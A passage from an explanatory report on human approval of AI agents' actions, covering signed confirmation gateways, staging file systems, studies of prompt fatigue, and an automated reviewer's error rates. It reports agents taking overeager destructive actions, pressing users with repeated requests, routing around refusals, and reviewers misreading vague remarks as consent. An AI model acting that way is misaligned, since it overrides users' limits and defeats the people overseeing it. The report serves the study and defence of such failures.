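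| Can she undo it? | No, the folder has no backup | Yes, she can cancel free of charge until 5 pm |

The current state reveals a mistake in both cases. The question "Delete 14 files?" would be accurate, but Ruth would probably say yes because she did ask the assistant to delete the drawings.

Operator's messages were clearer than a command but left out some of these details. In one example from OpenAI, the agent has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them, without saying how many there are or whether the user can get them back. She can check in the browser window, but the message doesn't prompt her to.

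### Binding the yes to the effect

If the agent writes the confirmation message, the user approves the agent's description of the action, which may be clear but not match the tool call. The call can also change after the user approves it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a system that addresses both problems. It places a gateway, a program on a separate computer, between the agent and its tools.

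1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call. The gateway turns it into a standard description that includes the tool, its arguments and everything it affects, and stores this description.
2. The gateway draws a card from the description and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent sits in a closed box marked as untrusted.
3. If the user agrees, her phone signs a code that is tied to this description.
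4. The gateway carries out the stored description, once. If the agent has meanwhile sent different arguments, the gateway refuses to run them.

In simplified form, the code is

$$h = H(\Delta), \qquad c = H(h, \mathit{id}, n)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the description, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The phone signs $c$, which combines the fingerprint $h$ with the approval number $\mathit{id}$ and a random number $n$ that the gateway uses only once. If the amount in $\Delta$ changes from £50 to £500, the fingerprint changes too, and the signature no longer matches.

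The confirmation card lists every recipient in its title and marks anyone the user hasn't written to before. If a user asks the agent to email a report to her boss and the agent adds a blind copy to a stranger, the agent's summary might mention only the boss, but the card lists both. Showing only the payee and the amount, as some payment systems do, protected simulated users less well because other details of an action can be wrong too.

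Kodathala and colleagues used a program that checks security proofs to show that nothing runs without the user's approval of that exact effect. The proof assumes that the user decides based on the confirmation card, not on what the agent says, that only the user can register their phone, and that the page displays the card accurately. The proof needs all three assumptions, and the first depends on the user paying attention.

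In their tests, this binding stopped every attempt to change or reuse an action after approval. Many developers don't have it yet. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes, the software on which developers build agents, and could measure binding in eight cases. Three passed, one passed in part, and four let the action change between approval and execution. Developers can close some of these gaps themselves, so the results describe the runtimes' built-in approval features, not every product built on them.

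The team measured how often the gateway would interrupt people by running it on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, which Shi and colleagues also used to test Progent. All 97 succeeded, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The average ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across the four kinds of work. The approvers were simulated, so the test doesn't measure how well people would respond to the prompts. It also replayed each task's correct tool calls, so a real agent that took a less direct route might trigger more prompts.

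A card built from a tool call also can't show facts missing from the call. It could list all 14 of Ruth's files without showing that the client has only 12 of them. To include the current state, a developer has to add a lookup that doesn't rely on what the agent reports.

#### What approval doesn't fix

Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their system. An agent can keep sending requests until the user gives in, and this tactic often worked against simulated users even though the gateway restricts the number of requests. Approval doesn't protect against actions that the rules allow without a prompt. For example, a rule that requires approval only for large payments may let through many small ones unless it also limits the total. Approval also doesn't stop information from leaking through files the agent may read, or users from knowingly agreeing to something harmful.

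Fewer prompts don't necessarily make an agent safer. In a simulation where users paid less attention with every prompt, asking about everything worked better than asking about nothing. Asking only about amounts and new payees worked slightly better than asking about everything, but most of the remaining harm then came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so the simulation is weak evidence for any one of them.

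### Expiry and proof that a person answered

An approval can also go out of date. Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an order for replacement machinery after checking the supplier, the quantity and the maximum price. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. Her approval should then lapse, and the agent should have to ask again. He also suggests a time limit, such as five minutes for one narrowly defined action, so that an approval given in the morning can't authorise a payment in the afternoon.

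Even an unchanged action can become wrong while it is pending. In an example from Vuppala's Biometric Update article, someone approves Emily's request to view a customer dashboard. Before giving her access, the system checks that she still works with that customer. If she has moved to another account, the system sends the request back for review.

Single-use approvals need care when a connection fails. Suppose Emily's request goes through but the reply gets lost, so the agent sends the request again. Treating the second request as new could create a duplicate, and rejecting it would leave her unsure whether the first had worked. Vuppala's design answers the repeated request with the original tracking number.

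Users may also not reply. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index's catalogue of agent products, the agent can sometimes continue without the feedback it has asked for. Continuing is reasonable if it asked which of two fonts the user prefers, but not if it asked whether to send a payment. Zhong and colleagues built a file system for agents that treats silence as a refusal.

The system also needs to verify who gave the confirmation. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from another study in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, then asked again. Someone other than its owner gave both answers in the same conversation. A chat message is poor proof of the owner's approval because anyone who can write in the chat can send one, possibly including the agent.

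The passkey that Vuppala recommends is stronger evidence. But when Kodathala and colleagues tested approval with a passkey on a phone, it worked no better than showing the same card on the agent's own computer. The simulated attackers never took over that computer's display, so the test couldn't show the phone's main advantage. The phone also leaves a signed record that other people can check later. Neither a passkey nor a face scan shows that the user read the card.

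### Signed payment mandates

This problem arose in payment systems before it arose in agents. Under European rules from 2018, the code that authorises a remote payment applies only to one amount and one payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, applies a similar idea to purchases that agents make. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the user sees the shopping cart on a screen that the agent doesn't control, then signs a "cart mandate", typically with a key stored in her device's hardware. If she won't be present for a purchase, she can instead sign an open mandate that sets limits. Ruth might allow her assistant to buy up to 40 rolls of paper a month if the price falls below £15 a roll.

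In this report's terms, the cart mandate is a confirmation and the open mandate is a permission. The open mandate leaves more decisions to the agent, so if Ruth forgets to specify the width, the agent can stay within every limit and still buy paper that doesn't fit her plotter.

A signed cart doesn't rule out that mistake either. Kodathala and colleagues cite an analysis of the protocol that concludes that a valid signature doesn't guarantee a purchase is what the user intended. The signature does help afterwards, because Ruth, the shop and the bank can all see what she agreed to.

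### Undo instead of a warning

Every confirmation described so far works only if the user notices the problem before she agrees. Designers of ordinary software have long argued against relying on her to notice it then. In *The Humane Interface* (2000), Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, explained that people who must confirm every deletion soon click "yes" out of habit, as part of deleting, without stopping to think. People often realise their mistake a moment later, when only undo can help.

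Undo also takes up the user's time only when something has gone wrong. At 20 seconds each, confirming all 100 tasks in OpenAI's first test of Operator would take her 33 minutes. If the eight easily reversed mistakes took three minutes each to fix, undoing them would take 24 minutes, and she would not have to read 100 confirmation messages carefully. Undo might not have been available for the other five mistakes. In the decision rule from the earlier section on asking, undo reduces the loss $L$ from a wrong action.

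Undo works well only if someone notices the damage. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, among reports where it is known whether and when the affected users noticed, 10% of users didn't notice until later and another 8% were still unaware when the case became public. Agents were little help, since in 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A recycle bin that empties after a day would have permanently deleted its contents before some of these users noticed.

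Many people permanently lost files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved damage that nobody could fully repair, 29% took considerable work to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to report a disaster than a small mishap, so the share of permanent losses in everyday use is probably lower.

### Staging and snapshots

Programmers can already undo many changes with Git, which records versions of a project's files. But Git covers only the files a programmer has chosen to track, and 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the collection did harm outside the project. An agent can also delete Git's history, because the history is stored in an ordinary folder.

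Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. They call this staging. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS leaves the original unchanged and stores the new version separately, but shows it to the agent as if it had replaced the original. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the result.

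YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If the agent sees that something has gone wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. The agent can't apply its own changes to the real files.

To test this, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 ordinary jobs in which a command secretly did damage. One command was supposed to check code for errors but also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 jobs. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to watch for any. In the other three, the agent took the changes for a normal part of the job, as when a script copied the source files to a new place and then deleted the originals. These changes were still only staged, so a user could have rejected them.

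The projects in this test had at most 41 lines of code, so two missing files were easy to spot. In a large project, where one command may change hundreds of files, an agent could more easily overlook one changed by mistake.

YoloFS also interrupted users less. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user answers per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it succeeded about equally often (99% and 98%). Codex also needed only 0.4, because it runs most commands in a sandbox without asking. The count includes only the points at which an agent had to wait for the user, so it excludes the review at the end.

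That review is still a confirmation, but it shows the changes made to the files instead of a command whose effects are uncertain. It also happens only once, when the user can judge the work as a whole. A long session could still produce more changes than they are willing to read.

### Where undo is impossible

Staging works for files because YoloFS controls them, but it can't recall a delivered email. Mail programs that let users "undo" sending hold the message for a few seconds first, which is a form of staging. A longer delay gives the sender more time to notice a mistake but is unsuitable for urgent messages.

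Even when a bank or supplier agrees to return a payment, the refund may arrive too late for someone who needed the money for rent. An agent can prepare a payment, just as it can draft an email, and leave the final step to the user.

Undo can't reverse a disclosure. If an agent sends out a password, the owner can change it, but a client who has read about the firm's lost contract will still know. Leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in Zhong and colleagues' study. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads from places such as her home folder, and names the file. She can refuse once or for good. A request that names a file is easier to judge than a command, and her answer applies to that file whichever command tries to open it.

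### What official texts ask for

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, similarly advises organisations to define checkpoints for human approval, including before irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will be binding, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too readily, override or reverse their output, and stop them. The article generally doesn't require a person to approve each action. But when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

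These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a law that took effect in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 14 would not normally apply to an assistant that only sends mail and tidies folders, but it could apply if a firm in the EU used the same assistant to rank job applicants.

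## Do people check what they approve?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Many people also reduce the number of prompts they see, or turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. On these figures, nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that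 skips permission prompts.

Automatic approval, which turns prompts off, played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of misuse and security flaws that Zhong and colleagues collected. Some of the users involved knowingly accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

Anthropic published the August figures to explain why it was making an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. It therefore had an interest in showing that people are bad at reviewing prompts, though its usage figures come from a very large number of real decisions.

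### What an approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of prompts. Anthropic suspects that many of them click without reading, but concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful user would approve those too, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people read the prompts.

Suppose two developers each see 1,000 approval prompts, 30 of them for harmful commands. One refuses exactly those 30. The other refuses four harmful commands and 26 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the first catches every harmful command, while the second catches only 13% of them.

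Harmful requests may also be much rarer than this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. A user who read every request and refused only the irreversible ones would approve more than 99%.

The rejected plans are somewhat better evidence, because they show that users do object when they have something to judge. But a plan can be unsatisfactory in more ways than a command can. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design or has remembered another requirement. So some of the gap between 39% and 3% must reflect how often plans need changing, as well as how closely people read them.

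### A dangerous command among routine ones

A better test is to show people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which told them they were taking part in a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

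The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers approved almost everything, so they added little protection beyond the reviewer's. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

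The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many prompts. Testers who worked through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start, which would explain some of the difference. But fatigue can't be the whole problem, since even early in a session about five testers in six approved the dangerous command.

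#### How far the result carries

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk. Some may have noticed the command and approved it anyway because nothing there mattered to them. A developer whose own code was at risk might have stopped. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so the true rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

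The experiment also tested only commands that were clearly dangerous from their text, which suits a reviewer that has learned to recognise such commands. It doesn't show who would do better with an ordinary-looking command aimed at the wrong object, such as deleting the March deployment when the user meant the April one. The user's judgement should be most useful here, because she knows which one she meant. Because it included no harmless commands, the experiment also can't show how often each side would block them, which the next section covers.

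Finally, Anthropic studied its own product and used the results to support a decision about it. An independent replication, with developers working on their own projects, would be far more convincing. Still, these weaknesses would have to be severe to reverse a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89% for commands of this kind.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. In May and June 2026, it used a model to grade sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. People chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

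### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People who don't read approval prompts may still be supervising the agent, because they can watch it work and stop it. Anthropic's February study looked for signs of such supervision in Claude Code. Among people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

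Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, fewer approvals don't mean less oversight, and a law requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making them safer.

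People may instead stop paying attention once the agent has worked well for a while. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Like the approval rate, this figure is weak evidence, since most turns may have needed no intervention. But the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is weak evidence of vigilance too. A developer who has switched off the prompts can no longer refuse a tool call, so she has to interrupt to make the same correction. The averages also don't show whether the people who switched off prompts are the ones who interrupt more.

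People's reasons for interrupting an agent suggest that they mainly watch whether the work is going well. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 17%, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. The five reasons Anthropic lists do not include preventing a dangerous action.

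A developer who is watching an agent may still see the command that deletes a database only after it has run, so active monitoring works best alongside a sandbox or a way to undo changes. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, so the same habits may not work in other fields.

The study gives other possible explanations for the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code's settings at the time also asked for approval by default, which encouraged beginners to check each action. Both could produce the observed pattern even if users' judgement did not improve.

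Some of the oversight comes from the agent itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval. Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

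People seem to be least involved in the most complex tasks, which may also be the hardest to check afterwards. On Anthropic's public interface, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper estimates, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### What practitioners say they do

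Usage records can't show what people were thinking when they clicked. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions.

In one survey, fewer than half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 31.8% said they checked which file the request named, while 25.2% said they looked mainly at the command or title. These answers may well overstate how carefully people check. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than the 47.7% who said they read the requests carefully.

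Respondents used signs of risk to decide what to check carefully. Three quarters checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all were more willing to let an agent read than make changes. Most were less willing to approve an action that didn't fit the task, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

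This is a sensible way to save effort, and it explains how someone can approve 97% of prompts and still feel in control. But it works only if risky requests look different from the others. A developer who has approved 40 test runs may not notice that the next command also deletes a folder.

#### What repeated approval means

A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then stopped caring because the requests were so similar. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

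Others had become more willing to grant permissions because the agent had proved reliable, so repeated approval sometimes does reflect trust. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a harness can't distinguish this trust from habit, fatigue or deadline pressure by counting clicks. They warn against systems that learn from past approvals which actions to allow in future. Such a system could treat approvals a developer gave when tired as her considered policy and keep applying it.

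#### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, most of them living in the United States, for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They asked how often the developers approved each of seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

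Developers who checked code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance.

Wu and colleagues think this may be because reviewing code is so different from reviewing an action. A developer reviews code after the agent has written it, usually in a diff that marks every changed line. To review an action, she has to predict its effect before it happens, often in the middle of other work. That effect may never appear in the code, as when the agent reads a password or deletes data elsewhere.

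Developers who knew about the dangers didn't report checking more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which could have explained both the knowledge and the habit. For most types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

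Developers who allowed an agent more autonomy tended to approve more of its requests without close review, and showed no sign of using other safeguards more. Wu and colleagues suggest that some may have shifted their attention from approving requests to watching the agent work, since 57% said they watched its output and intervened when necessary. As in Anthropic's data, they intervened mostly over the quality of the work. About two thirds stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

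Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample represents all developers. Approving an action without close review isn't always a mistake, since a familiar test command doesn't need checking every time. The answers therefore describe habits and don't measure how many harmful actions developers approved. But because many working developers describe the same habit, it is unlikely that Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command only because they had nothing to lose.

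### Warnings before agents

People ignored permission requests long before agents made them. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether phone users noticed the list of permissions that Android displayed before installing an app. The study surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, about 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Egelman (2012), a co-author, added in a presentation that 42% of the people in the laboratory did not know the permissions existed.

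The Android list appeared after someone had already decided to install an app, so it was an obstacle. An agent's permission prompt is the same kind of obstacle, but it may appear a hundred times a day. As with Raskin's deletion prompts, people pay less attention to a warning that keeps appearing, an effect called habituation. Wu and colleagues cite, among other evidence, a brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues (2015) of how warnings that change their appearance can reduce habituation.

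The design of a prompt can also affect how carefully people check what they approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) draws on two earlier field studies. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept consent messages without much thought when they resemble familiar standard text. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends strongly on their design. These findings give some reason to hope that better prompts would help people supervise agents too.

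### Changing the prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each decided whether to approve 12 actions by an agent, half of them malicious. In one scenario, a user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send it. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer has to know where the contents came from.

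Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

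Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. Organising the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated effect on the rate of unsafe approvals ranges from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 4. When the danger depended on a link through several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 actions whether or not the facts were organised this way. Only 20 people used each prompt, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

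The benefit would also be smaller in ordinary work, where few requests are malicious. If ten of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and the rates in the table still held, people would stop about three more of them with the best prompt than with the short description. They would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours on the 1,000 requests. This would be worthwhile before a large payment, but not before every test run. People who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably become less careful too, as Hossain and colleagues warn.

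According to Wang and colleagues, most products' approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, while richer displays such as diffs generally accompany file edits. The usual prompt is therefore closer to the top of the table.

#### Fewer prompts

Letting commands run automatically inside a sandbox can reduce approval prompts. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code. Fewer prompts save time and might prevent fatigue, but this figure doesn't show that people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

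An experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives reason to doubt that people check what they approve. In it, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking an airport ride. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

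The people with rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% in the group without rules, which decided every time. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group without rules.

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who had answered "never" didn't see those prompts, so those who did may have been more permissive. Yan also added some participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment. And 18 prompts are too few to test for the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50. But the result counts against assuming that people who see fewer prompts will check them better.

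Yan's participants refused far more of the unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. The participants saw plain descriptions of everyday actions, more than a third of which were unrequested. Of those who decided every time, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People can evidently judge an action when they understand what it would do and have a reason to check it.

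#### Untested proposals

Salerno and colleagues want prompts to show whether an action is reversible and to let users reject a whole approach, not just one command. One of their interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. A button for "don't try to do this at all" might have made his refusal clearer, but nobody in the study tried one.

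Wu and colleagues propose that agents confirm the goal before starting, vary their permission rules by risk, preview each action's effects and make mistakes recoverable. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other kinds of sensitive action without close review. This may be because people check more when they have something concrete to look at, or only because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs. Wu and colleagues list the benefit of previews as a hypothesis for others to test.

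A clearer prompt could make people too confident. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence. A summary of consequences carries the same risk if the software writing it has missed something. Hossain and colleagues propose showing people deliberately wrong summaries to see how many they catch.

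## Can an automated reviewer stand in for the user?

People miss a lot when they approve tool calls, so several companies now let a second model approve or block the calls for them. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 as an experimental option. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

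### How auto mode checks a tool call

Most tool calls never reach the reviewer. As Anthropic explains, calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do calls that match a narrow allow rule, and edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that allows all Python commands, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip review.

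The review then works as follows:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no to the question of whether to block the call. It gives no reasons, and its instructions are to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the call, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
3. If it blocks the call, the harness sends the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block.
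4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness hands control back to the user. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the harness ends the session.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations. An agent might claim that the user had already implied approval, or that a file was certainly its own, and the reviewer could believe it. The harness also withholds the results of tool calls, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. (A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attack.)

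If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a reviewer that doesn't see the tool results can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic tried showing the reviewer everything, but this made it worse at judging overeager actions. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

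#### What counts as authorisation

The reviewer is instructed to treat the user's request as authorised and anything the agent adds as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't permit a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order.

The reviewer first checks a call against more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data or turning off logging. It then checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement, and finally considers what the user asked for. Users can edit the rules and exceptions and tell the reviewer which outside services they trust. By default, it trusts only the project's repository.

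Delegation needs a separate check. When an agent passes part of its task to a second agent, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything in it would seem authorised. Auto mode reviews the instruction before the second agent starts, and the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first.

### Error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

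| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces the number of harmless calls the reviewer blocks, but it lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose ten of every 10,000 calls are overeager. The fast filter alone would wrongly block about 850 harmless calls and miss fewer than one overeager action. With both stages, the reviewer would wrongly block about 40 and miss nearly two. About five in six of its blocks would still be mistakes. The agent can usually recover from these by trying another way, but the user may not be able to undo a deletion that the reviewer misses.

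The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore left out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer may also find those harder to catch.

### When a loose remark passes for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission for the agent's force-push.

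Suppose a programmer asks the agent to clean up her pull request (PR), a set of changes that colleagues review before it becomes part of a project. The agent combines several untidy changes into one, which rewrites the history on her machine. The server's copy no longer matches, so the agent proposes a force-push, a command that overwrites the server's copy with hers. If a colleague added a correction there an hour ago, the force-push may remove it.

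The call is a shell command, so it goes to the reviewer, and the fast filter flags it. In the second stage, the reviewer identifies overwriting history as something it should block, then checks whether the user authorised it. It treats "clean up the PR" as authorisation and allows the call.

The programmer asked for a clean-up, which can include a force-push, but she may only have wanted a clearer description or fewer stray files. The reviewer checked whether the action served her goal, when it should have checked whether her words covered an action that could do this much damage. It can make the same mistake by treating permission for one force-push as permission for the next. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tested did more harm than good.

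For some actions, Anthropic has since stopped the reviewer from considering the user's consent. For example, auto mode should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This prevents the mistake only for actions that someone has listed in advance.

### Harm in real sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, published in August 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. All the sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. The grading model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows from a production database (7) to irreversible harm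 to a whole company (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

The two percentages cover harm with a severity of 7 or more. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This is the only one of Anthropic's comparisons that concerns harm in ordinary work, but it has serious weaknesses. The percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions per 10,000, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged sessions in each mode, so readers can't compare the rates of harm across all sessions. It also doesn't report how many sessions it graded, so they can't calculate a margin of error.

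Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve each action by hand may be working on riskier systems. The grading model might also make the same errors as the reviewer. If both treated "clean up the PR" as a request for a force-push, the grading model would record the damage as something the user had asked for, and the figure for auto mode would be too low.

#### From option to default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some received a prompt inviting them to switch. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. Enterprise account administrators will get an email before the change reaches their organisations.

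Auto mode is therefore moving beyond programming, but the August evidence covers only Claude Code. Office users may have no version control to restore an edited file and may be less able to notice that something has gone wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Cursor and Codex

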